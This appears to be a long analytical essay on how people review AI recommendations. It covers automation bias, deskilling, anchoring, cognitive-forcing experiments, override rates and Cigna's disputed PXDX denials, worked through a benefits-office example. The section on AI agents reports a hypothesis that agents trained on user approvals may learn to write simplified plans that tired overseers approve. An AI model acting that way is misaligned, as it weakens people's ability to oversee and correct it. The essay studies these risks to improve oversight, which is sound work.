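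Whether a division of attention is sensible also depends on whose interests count. Checking takes the caseworker's time and effort, but errors mostly harm the claimant. Spatola argues that scarce time, productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational for an official to rely on the system. If he is right, telling caseworkers to be more vigilant will achieve little while the office still rewards them for speed. A caseworker with a daily target could wrongly refuse the woman with the insurance payment and still be using his time sensibly from his own point of view.

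### A larger caseload leaves less time per claim

Attention can also fall for a purely arithmetical reason. The average time available for a claim is

seconds per claim = reviewers × hours per reviewer × 3,600 / number of claims

The ten caseworkers each have 100 hours a month for reviewing, or 3.6 million seconds in total. An AI that prepares claims quickly may lead the office to take on more of them with the same staff.

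| Claims per month | Seconds per claim | Share of claims that can get a six-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 360 | 100% |
| 20,000 | 180 | 50% |
| 40,000 | 90 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 36 | 10% |
| 3,000,000 | 1.2 | 0.3% |

The office handles 40,000 claims a month. Its caseworkers could give a random quarter of them a full six-minute check and accept the AI's recommendation on the rest, or they could spend 90 seconds on every claim.

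The AI makes 2,000 errors on 40,000 claims. If caseworkers check a quarter of the claims as carefully as before, they correct 200 errors and create 95, which leaves 1,895. The net reduction is 105 errors, the same as when the office had 10,000 claims. With a fixed staff and random selection, it stays at 105 however many claims arrive.

The result of spending 90 seconds on each claim depends on what caseworkers do when they hurry. Suppose their catch rate falls to 15% and their false-override rate stays at 1%. They then correct 300 errors and create 380, which leaves 2,080 errors, and the office would do better to follow the AI without review. The ratio of the two rates is now 15, below the break-even value of 19. Hurried caseworkers may instead accept almost everything. Both rates then approach zero, the total stays close to 2,000, and the office pays for 1,000 hours of review that changes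 almost no decisions.

### The Cigna denials

The last row of the table uses a figure from a real dispute over Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In March 2023, ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation with The Capitol Forum. According to internal documents the reporters saw, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 30,000 hours at six minutes per request.

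The system behind these denials is called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It checks whether the test or treatment on a claim is on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor, who must sign off on the denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the doctor's role is a form of mandatory review.

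Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of the cases they had handled, and one doctor's scorecard listed 121,000 denials for January and February 2022.

One of the rejected claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal. An outside reviewer then read the patient's medical record and judged the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, so its doctors would rarely learn from appeals that they had been wrong.

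Cigna disputes this account. It told the reporters that their work was "biased and incomplete" and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. In a class action that followed, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm". The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side set out its position, includes Cigna's statement that the figure of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate. In the same filing, Cigna said its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, but it did not say that they read the patient's medical records.

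The judge dismissed the plaintiffs' main claim for benefits in March 2025 but let some of them pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. The court has set the trial of those claims for 30 November 2027, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) on deadlines.

The 1.2-second figure, even if accurate, does not measure how many denials were wrong. The former Cigna executive who developed PXDX told ProPublica that PXDX identified claims the company had a right to deny. But a doctor who spends about a second on a claim has almost no chance of finding a reason to disagree, so the final decisions would be about as accurate as the matching list. On the former employees' account, the doctors' speed also has little to do with fading attention, because even a fully alert doctor on her first day would have had no patient file in front of her.

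### Unaided skill fades

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators of automatic systems would lose the skills they need when the automation fails. A caseworker who has seen the system's recommendation to "refuse" or "grant" at the top of every claim for six months may become worse at judging how to classify a $2,400 deposit. He would then catch a smaller share of the system's errors, even if he had plenty of time and checked every document.

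The best-known evidence for this in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) investigated how doctors used to this software performed without it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI at the end of 2021.

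Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

According to The Hospitalist, once the centres had AI, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, which makes it less likely that doctors were saving the AI for patients with more to find. However, the comparison between the periods before and after AI was introduced was not randomised. Sánchez points out that seasonal variation, a change in the mix of patients or another trend could explain the fall, and that the study covered only three months on either side of the introduction, in one country.

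Detection fell more in centres that had started with higher rates, which surprised the researchers. Doctors there may have had more skill to lose. But chance would produce the same pattern, because an unusually high rate in one period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one in the next.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 endoscopists who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after researchers removed it. The trial counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, whether or not it was an adenoma.

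| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after using the AI differed significantly from its rate before. Among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better.

The Norwegian trial does not directly rebut the Polish finding, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have got into the habit of searching the screen less actively, rather than lost skill. This would fit an earlier experiment, which found that endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter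 distance when they had AI.

The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI were 0.93 times what they had been before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors' colonoscopies in the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary learning may have hidden some loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

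Other studies of colonoscopy are more reassuring, though they have similar problems. Pedersen and colleagues describe a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result a reassuring signal. But the study lasted three years, so doctors had time to improve for reasons unrelated to AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, but the study included only six endoscopists.

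So the evidence for lasting deskilling in colonoscopy is weak, but a temporary decline remains plausible among doctors who switch between working with and without AI. That is more relevant to a reviewer, who normally has the AI every day. It is less clear how far either result applies to a caseworker, who weighs documents instead of scanning moving images.

A loss of skill can also distort the person-alone test. In the running example, a caseworker without AI makes 1,500 errors on 10,000 claims. If his skill fades until he would make 2,000 on his own, he and the AI together could make 1,800 and still pass, even though he made only 1,500 before the office bought the AI. A fair comparison requires a measurement of unaided accuracy from before the office started using the AI.

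### AI agents that ask for approval

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as a coding assistant that edits files and runs commands. Many agents need a user's approval before they act, so users have to review a stream of proposed actions, often while trying to do their own work.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. An overseer has to understand the task, follow the agent's plan and notice when something looks wrong, but agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than people can read them. Users who face repeated approval requests develop what Anthropic, the developer of the coding assistant Claude Code, calls "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Over time, they also do less of the work themselves and lose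 the expertise they need to spot mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues add that if a developer treats users' approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident, simplified plans that tired people will approve. Those plans would make it even harder for users to notice problems.

This position paper reports no experiment of its own, and the studies it cites support some steps of its argument better than others. One study provides fairly direct evidence about oversight. It found that experienced developers overseeing coding agents took shortcuts by treating the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Another study found weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but writing an essay with AI differs from checking an agent's work. The training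 loop is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential".

The summary of the argument, "oversight degrades the overseer", is stronger than this evidence supports. Much of the evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, so it cannot separate the effect of checking the AI from the effect of no longer doing the task by hand. The Norwegian trial also makes it doubtful that any loss is permanent.

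Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge the results of search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as a plan unfolds. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. This is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to check than search results, but showing that people get worse at checking them over time would require following the same overseers for months.

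The paper's recommendations include enforced breaks, moving people between tasks and regular work without AI. One advantage of breaks and rotation is that reviewers don't have to notice their own fatigue. Regular work without AI may not be enough to preserve skill, since the Polish endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without it and their detection rate fell anyway.

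## Who judges first, and what it costs to disagree

An office decides whether caseworkers see the AI's recommendation before or after forming their own view, and whether changing the recommendation is as easy as accepting it or much harder. Both choices affect how often caseworkers disagree with the AI.

### Anchoring and the independent first judgement

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or answer one sees. If the word "refuse" is already at the top of the claim, the caseworker starts from a refusal and has to find a reason to move away from it.

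People often don't notice this influence. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people in the United States to rate four products sold on Amazon. Some read an AI summary of the customer reviews before the reviews themselves, and others read the reviews first. The summary changed people's opinions more when it came first, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary and often underestimated how much the summary had swayed them. The result suggests that asking caseworkers whether the AI influences them is a poor way to find out, although rating consumer products is very different from deciding benefit claims.

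When the recommendation is a number, researchers can measure its pull by recording a person's estimate before and after they see it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A caseworker who first estimates a claimant's monthly income at $1,000, sees the AI's estimate of $2,000 and settles on $1,500 has given the AI a weight of 0.5. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave it 0.51 on average, and the AI's influence appeared stronger under time pressure. Averaging two equally good estimates usually beats relying on either, so a weight of 0.5 can be reasonable. It is a mistake when the AI's estimate is much worse than the person's own.

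The obvious remedy is to require an independent first judgement, which the person records before seeing the AI's recommendation. With the woman's insurance payment, the caseworker would read the bank statement, enter "grant" and only then learn that the AI recommended refusal. To follow the AI, he would have to abandon an answer he had already worked out, which should be harder than accepting the AI's answer before reading the evidence. Researchers treat this requirement as a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system to interrupt quick acceptance and make people think.

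### An early test of cognitive forcing

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs on 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

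The experiment compared six conditions, of which the last three in the table are the forcing designs.

| Condition | How the participant decided |
|---|---|
| No AI | Chose without help |
| Explanation | Saw the AI's suggestion and its reasons at once |
| Uncertainty | Saw the same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure |
| On demand | Could click a button to see the suggestion and reasons |
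| Update | Chose alone, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer |
| Wait | Waited 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared |

Buçinca and colleagues pooled the two designs that showed the suggestion at once and the three forcing designs. These are the shares of meals for which participants found the right ingredient:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
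| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing helped people a good deal when the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Across all meals, it made almost no difference. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, participants found the right ingredient in about 72% of meals if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% with forcing. With forcing, they seem to have rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. If the same changes held with an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by almost four percentage points. This estimate is rough because the five-point difference between the groups could partly be chance.

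The three forcing designs in this experiment did not differ significantly from one another, so the benefit could have come from the 30-second wait or the button just as well as from the first judgement. Later researchers still often cite the experiment as evidence for judging first.

The benefit also depended on people's "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy mental effort. On meals the AI got wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best substitute) from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait and from 3% to 6% among people low in it. The smaller increase could be chance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another experiment, with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

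When the AI was wrong, participants tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. If an office lets caseworkers vote on the review screen, they may therefore choose one that leads them to miss more of the AI's mistakes.

### Heart sounds and an AI that gets worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the order of judgement on its own, with an AI that became less reliable during the experiment. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 37.5% were final-year medical students. The rest were residents (39.6%) and experienced doctors (22.9%).

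The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Before starting, they learned that the AI had been right 96% of the time in validation. A random half saw the AI's verdict just before each recording. The other half listened first, gave an answer and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the verdict, could replay the recording and gave a final answer.

The recordings came in four blocks of ten. Schlicker and colleagues edited the verdicts so that the AI was right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with the picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that the system had failed.

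Participants' final answers were right 81.5% of the time in the first block and 58.3% in the last, where every AI verdict was wrong. Over the whole experiment, it made no significant difference whether people judged before or after seeing the AI's verdict. In the last block, those who judged first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's verdict first. Because there were only two possible answers, the last-block percentages are also the rates at which participants caught the AI's errors.

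The 12.5-point gap is little more than one recording in ten per person. Given the spread of scores, its 95% confidence interval is roughly −2 to 27 points, so judging first may have done no harm even in that block. But the result does not support the idea that judging first helps.

The first answers also measure how well the same people do without the AI, which many experiments don't measure. Their unaided accuracy did not change significantly as the AI got worse. In the first block, participants with the AI did worse than the AI alone, so they failed the AI-alone test. In the other three blocks, they did better than the failing AI but worse than their unaided first answers, so they failed the person-alone test. In the last block, anyone who changed an answer to match the AI replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

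After the experiment, only 12.5% of participants, three in each group, reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed (41.7% of those who saw the AI's verdict first and 33.3% of those who judged first).

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves when they should have doubted the AI. People who judged first became less confident in their initial answers over the four blocks, although those answers remained just as accurate. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. The AI's advertised accuracy of 96% may have led them to treat each disagreement as their own mistake. This explanation is tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis.

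The experiment has other limits. Participants had no patient in front of them and no information such as vital signs, and few real systems would fail this fast or this completely. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have played a part. In the last block, the AI's reliability and the pictures changed together, so it is unclear which mattered more. But the mismatched pictures did not make people's first answers noticeably worse, so they probably don't explain the whole drop after people saw the verdicts.

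### Whom to believe after a disagreement

It was reasonable for participants to defer to the AI, given what they had heard about it. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time and assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. If there are only two possible answers, either she or the AI must be right whenever they disagree. She expects to be right and the AI wrong in 0.80 × 0.04, or 3.2%, of all cases, and the reverse in 0.20 × 0.96, or 19.2%. So when they disagree, she should expect to be right only one time in seven, and she should usually switch to the AI's answer.

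If the AI is right only half the time, she will be right in four out of five disagreements and should usually keep her answer. An independent first judgement reveals the disagreement, but she needs to know how accurate the AI is to decide how to resolve it.

She can judge whether the AI is working partly by how often it disagrees with her. An AI that is right 96% of the time should disagree with her on about two recordings in ten, and one that is always wrong would disagree on about eight. The participants who judged first could have noticed this pattern, but only a third said they had noticed any decline. Software could count disagreements and raise an alarm when they became more common. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction, because they can monitor many cases at once.

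In two experiments with non-experts, people also gave up good first judgements. For *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) first asked 150 people from Spain to judge three invented criminal cases. The witness statements in each case pointed to either guilt or innocence, and participants chose a high, medium or low probability of guilt. Assessments from a supposed AI matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

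In the third case, the AI's assessment was wrong. Of the people who judged the case before seeing the assessment, 66.2% gave the right answer. They then saw the assessment, with one button to confirm it and another to modify it, and 43.2% of their decisions were right. Among people who saw the assessment first, 34.2% made the right decision at that step, and the difference between 34.2% and 43.2% could be chance.

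Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's wrong assessment, while 58 corrected it. The other 67 changed it to "medium", so they rejected the AI's answer but didn't trust the witnesses enough to choose the opposite one.

Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 people, nine cases and clearer witness statements. Judgements were again closer to the evidence when people made them before seeing a wrong assessment, but this advantage disappeared once they saw it. Only 31.3% of those who judged first decided all three misleading cases correctly, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the assessment first.

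These findings partly agree with the meal experiment, where participants given wrong advice also did worse than people who had no AI, even when the design forced them to think. The results conflict on whether forcing people to think made wrong advice less harmful, and several differences between the experiments could explain this.

Most obviously, Buçinca and colleagues averaged three designs, so judging first may have contributed little to the improvement. Their AI's mistakes were also easier to spot, because it listed the ingredients it had recognised and anyone who looked at the plate could see that it had missed the rice or the bread. The heart-sound AI gave only "normal" or "abnormal", with no reasons to check. Participants had also heard that it was 96% accurate, but its accuracy had fallen well below that by the second block. Agudo and colleagues did not state an accuracy rate, though,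 so an inflated one cannot be the whole reason people abandon a first judgement.

### When the AI is more accurate than the person

Holding on to a first judgement is useful only if the judgement is often right. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's output with the image, while others made a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the output.

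Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnoses when it differed. They found the AI less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so seeing its output from the start improved diagnosis, but only marginally, because people also followed its mistakes. For findings that could threaten the animal's life, the order made very little difference.

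The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose images on which experts often disagreed. Judging first did not take longer overall, which surprised them.

The benefits office faces a similar problem. Suppose the caseworker independently judges all 10,000 claims first, with his usual 85% accuracy, and his mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker's first judgement right | 8,075 | 425 |
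| Caseworker's first judgement wrong | 1,425 | 75 |

He and the AI disagree on 1,850 claims, and he is right about 425 of them, or 23%. If he always keeps his first answer, the office makes 1,500 errors. If he always switches to the AI's answer, it makes 500 and has paid him to judge 10,000 claims without changing any decision. He can beat the AI only by choosing well when to switch. For example, if he keeps half of his 425 right answers and only a tenth of his 1,425 wrong ones, the office makes about 430 errors.

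Agudo and colleagues propose having a third party settle such disagreements. If a second caseworker decided the 1,850 disputed claims and got 85% of them right, the office would make about 353 errors, including the 75 claims on which the AI and the first caseworker made the same mistake. To beat the AI alone, the second caseworker would need to be right on at least 77% of the disputed claims, and might not be, since these may well be the hardest claims.

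With a capable AI, the order of judgement may matter little. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, reports a randomised trial in which 70 US physicians worked through difficult written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who used the AI from the start scored 85%, and those who gave their own answers first scored 82%, a difference of 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The second group's initial answers, given without AI, had scored 75%, so both ways of using the AI produced higher scores than physicians working alone.

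Order did affect the part of the score most relevant to treatment, which covered the final diagnosis and next steps. Physicians who started with the AI scored 8.9% higher on this part. Among those who judged first, this part of the score rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's answer. When an AI is usually right, people who change their answers to match it will mostly be correcting mistakes.

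The trial also suggested that the AI can anchor on the physician's answer. Physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to complete its own analysis before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggest that it did not always do so. An AI that has already read the physician's answer may agree with the physician's mistakes. An office can prevent this by running the AI on the case before giving it the caseworker's answer.

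Other medical evidence also gives little support to a general rule that people should judge first. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, physicians rarely replaced a right answer with a wrong one after seeing AI suggestions. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than teams in which the clinician or the AI handed work to the other. A hand-off differs somewhat from an independent first judgement, so this comparison is only loosely relevant. The clearest reason to have people judge first may be that their initial answers show how accurate they are without the AI.

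### Making it harder to disagree

Designers can also influence a reviewer who is free to reject every recommendation. Kentucky passed a law in 2011 requiring judges to consider pretrial risk scores, though judges still decide whom to release. A judge who has to consider a defendant's high score may find it harder to defend releasing the defendant if an arrest follows.

A requirement to give reasons can affect decisions more if it applies to only one answer. In Britain, campaigners have reported that Home Office officials using IPIC, a tool for immigration cases, must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. If they are right, an official who finds both options equally doubtful can save effort by agreeing with the tool.

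We can put a rough number on this. Suppose a caseworker thinks there is a probability *p* that a recommendation is wrong, and that he cares only about deciding the claim correctly. With two possible answers, he should override whenever *p* is above 50%. Now suppose an override also takes effort, which he values at a fraction *k* of a right decision. He gains a right decision with probability *p* by overriding and 1 − *p* by accepting, so he overrides only if

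*p* − (1 − *p*) > *k*, or *p* > (1 + *k*) / 2

If avoiding a written explanation is worth 0.4 of a right decision to the reviewer, he will override a recommendation only when he thinks it is more than 70% likely to be wrong, up from 50%. He can still override any recommendation, but he will now accept those he thinks are 60% likely to be wrong.

Requiring a caseworker to explain why he overrides the AI can improve decisions if he tends to be overconfident. The sceptical caseworker from the earlier table corrects 400 of the AI's 500 mistakes but adds 475 of his own, leaving 575 errors. If the requirement stops 100 of his good overrides and 300 of his bad ones, the total falls to 375. The careful caseworker makes 200 good overrides and 95 bad ones, leaving 395 errors. If the requirement stops 80 of his good overrides and 40 of his bad ones, the total rises to 435. An office therefore needs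 to know which kind of caseworker it has before it makes disagreement harder.

Writing a reason may also improve the check, since a caseworker who has to name the document behind his decision may go back and read it. To get this benefit for acceptances as well as overrides, the office could ask for a reason for every decision. At one minute each, reasons for all 10,000 decisions would take 167 hours, compared with about 5 hours for the careful caseworker's 295 overrides, and most of the reasons for accepting would soon become a stock phrase. The office could instead ask for reasons for all overrides and a random sample of acceptances, without telling caseworkers in advance which acceptances it will sample.

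Requiring a supervisor's approval makes disagreement slower and more awkward, but the supervisor may catch a mistaken override. The Allegheny County hotline required approval to close some high-risk calls. In the benefits office, a perfect supervisor who checked only the careful caseworker's overrides would stop all 95 bad ones and reduce total errors from 395 to 300. The remaining 300 are wrong recommendations that he accepted, so she never sees them. If caseworkers start accepting doubtful recommendations to avoid asking her, the number of these errors will grow.

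A preset default changes behaviour even though overriding it takes only seconds. If "refuse" is already selected when the claim opens, the caseworker can accept it with one click but must open a menu to change it. The preset answer can also look like the normal one, and it goes through when the caseworker is in a hurry. An office could leave the field blank, so that either decision takes the same number of clicks. If it must have a default, it could choose the answer whose mistakes are easier to correct. For a benefit claim that is probably "grant", since the office can try to reclaim a wrongful payment.

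### How to read an override rate

RisCanvi, a system used in Catalan prisons, estimates the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Staff first choose which information it should use. An official can then confirm or modify the resulting assessment, but a different person must validate any modification. Agudo and colleagues cite Saura and Aragó's finding that officials disagree with the algorithm only 3.2% of the time.

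That number is low, but by itself it cannot show whether the officials are failing to check. With the earlier symbols, where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-override rate,

override rate = *a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Many combinations of *a*, *c* and *f* give an override rate of 3.2%, which in the benefits office would mean 320 overrides on 10,000 claims. The table shows how much the results behind those overrides could differ.

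| AI accuracy | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Errors without review | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 320 | 0 | 500 | 180 |
| 95% | 200 | 120 | 500 | 420 |
| 95% | 16 | 304 | 500 | 788 |
| 99% | 100 | 220 | 100 | 220 |
| 80% | 320 | 0 | 2,000 | 1,680 |

In the third row, the caseworker overrides at random and makes the decisions much worse. In the fourth, he catches all of the AI's mistakes but introduces more than he corrects, so his override rate of 3.2% is too high. In the last row, every override is right, but he misses five-sixths of the AI's mistakes. A manager who knew only the override rate could not tell these offices apart.

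A high override rate doesn't show that people are checking well either. Most participants in the first criminal-case experiment overrode the AI's wrong assessment, but more of them changed it to "medium" than to the right answer. When a form has more than two answers, someone has to look at what the reviewer chose instead.

Agudo and colleagues contrast the 3.2% with RisCanvi's record. According to the report they cite, only 18% of the inmates it classed as high risk reoffended. Officials do not see this figure when they use the system, so some may take "high risk" to mean that an inmate will probably reoffend. But a group in which 18% reoffend can still be much riskier than the rest of the prison population, so the other 82% of these assessments were not necessarily mistakes that officials should have changed. The figure also leaves out everyone the tool placed in a lower category.

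The way officials use RisCanvi may also explain the low rate. Staff choose the information that goes in, so they may settle some disagreements before the system produces an assessment. A second person must validate changes, which may discourage officials from making them or may stop changes that would have been wrong. Agudo and colleagues found far less agreement with a wrong AI in their own experiments, which imitated the confirm-and-modify screen, and they say more research is needed to explain the difference.

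An override rate is easier to interpret alongside the rate at which people disagree with the AI before they see its answer. In the Dane County bail trial, that comparison showed that most of the agreement between judge and formula was not caused by the formula's influence. The caseworker in the running example would disagree with the AI on 18.5% of claims if he judged them first. If he overrode only 3.2% under ordinary review, seeing the recommendation or the effort of changing it must have removed about 1,500 disagreements. That could still be an improvement, because he would have been wrong in 77% of the original disagreements. To find out, the office would have to establish the right answer for some of the claims on which he changed his mind.

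## Optional consultation: who asks the AI, when, and how often

Under optional consultation, a caseworker decides whether to ask the AI for a recommendation and, if he asks, whether to follow it. Under mandatory review, he sees every recommendation whether he needs it or not, so he makes only the second decision. When consultation is optional, he may not ask about the claims where the AI would help most.

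Optional consultation works only if people know when they are unsure, and if they tend to be unsure about the cases they would get wrong. Suppose a claimant receives $600 from the same person every month. The caseworker is certain that the money is a loan from her brother, so he leaves it out of her income and grants the claim. The money is actually rent from a lodger, which the programme counts as income, and the AI has classified it correctly. The caseworker could learn this by pressing a button, but he sees no reason to press it.

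### The arithmetic of selective consultation

The caseworker in the running example makes 1,500 errors on 10,000 claims when he works alone. Suppose he consults the AI on 2,000 of the claims and always follows its advice. If the AI's errors are independent of his, it is wrong on 5% of the claims he asks about, or 100.

If he picks the 2,000 claims at random, he decides the other 8,000 with his usual error rate of 15%. That gives 1,200 errors, and the AI's 100 bring the total to 1,300. If 900 of the 2,000 are claims he would have got wrong, only 600 of his own errors remain and the total is 700. In general,

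errors = *E* − *h* + *e* × *n*

where *E* is the number of errors he makes without the AI, *n* is the number of claims he asks about, *h* is how many of those he would have got wrong, and *e* is the AI's error rate.

| Which 2,000 claims he asks about | Claims among them he would have got wrong | Errors where he does not ask | Errors where he asks | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly claims he would have got right | 50 | 1,450 | 100 | 1,550 |
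| A random selection | 300 | 1,200 | 100 | 1,300 |
| Often claims he would have got wrong | 900 | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| All the claims he would have got wrong | 1,500 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The person-alone test is easy to pass here. Consulting the AI reduces his errors if he would have got more than 5% of the consulted claims wrong on his own, and even in a random selection he would get 15% wrong. To pass the AI-alone test, he has to make fewer errors than the AI. If he opens 2,000 of its recommendations, a fifth of the total, they must include more than 1,100 of the 1,500 claims he would otherwise get wrong.

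The assumption that he always follows the advice is optimistic. If he ignored a tenth of the advice that contradicted him, the 700 errors would become 780, because most of that advice would have been right.

The independence assumption may be too optimistic as well, since claims that puzzle the caseworker may also be hard for the AI. Suppose 300 of the AI's 500 errors fall among the 2,000 claims he asks about. The total number of errors then rises from 700 to 900. He also gets a poor impression of the AI, because it is right on 85% of the claims he asks about but 97.5% of the rest. He is right on 85% of all claims when he works alone, so he might conclude that the AI is no better than he is, even though he would have decided only 55% of the consulted claims correctly without it.

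### Do people ask when they need to?

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people in the United States to plan four events, such as a camping trip and an office retreat. For each event, participants could press a button to see advice from GPT-4. They asked for it 81% of the time, with 126 participants asking every time and 16 never asking.

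People asked for advice less often when they were confident in their own planning and more often when they were confident in the AI. The experiment found little evidence that confident people made better plans, so self-confidence may not have been a good guide to when to ask. Confidence had no statistically detectable link to the completeness of plans among participants who declined the advice, and the more confident participants who took it wrote slightly less complete plans. Completeness is a rough measure of quality because GPT-4 scored it by comparing the plans with a model answer.

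The researchers had also removed one important step from each piece of advice. Participants who asked for the advice included that step in 15% of their plans, compared with 30% for those who declined the advice. Some of this gap may come from differences between the people who asked and those who didn't.

In the first experiment in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 359 people tried to solve seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. A group of 121 had no AI and got 45.8% right. The other 238 could consult ChatGPT as they worked. The researchers had instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random.

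Participants consulted ChatGPT on just over half of the puzzles. They followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy was 71.0% on puzzles where it gave (or would have given) the right answer and 31.5% on the others.

These averages suggest that participants were no better than chance at choosing when to ask. On the puzzles where ChatGPT was right, they asked 54.4% of the time and followed 92.7% of the answers, which accounts for 50.4 of the 71.0 percentage points of accuracy. The other 20.6 points must come from the 45.6% of cases where they didn't ask, so they got about 45% of those right, the same as people with no AI did on the full set. If participants had mainly asked about puzzles they would have got wrong, they should have done much better on the rest.

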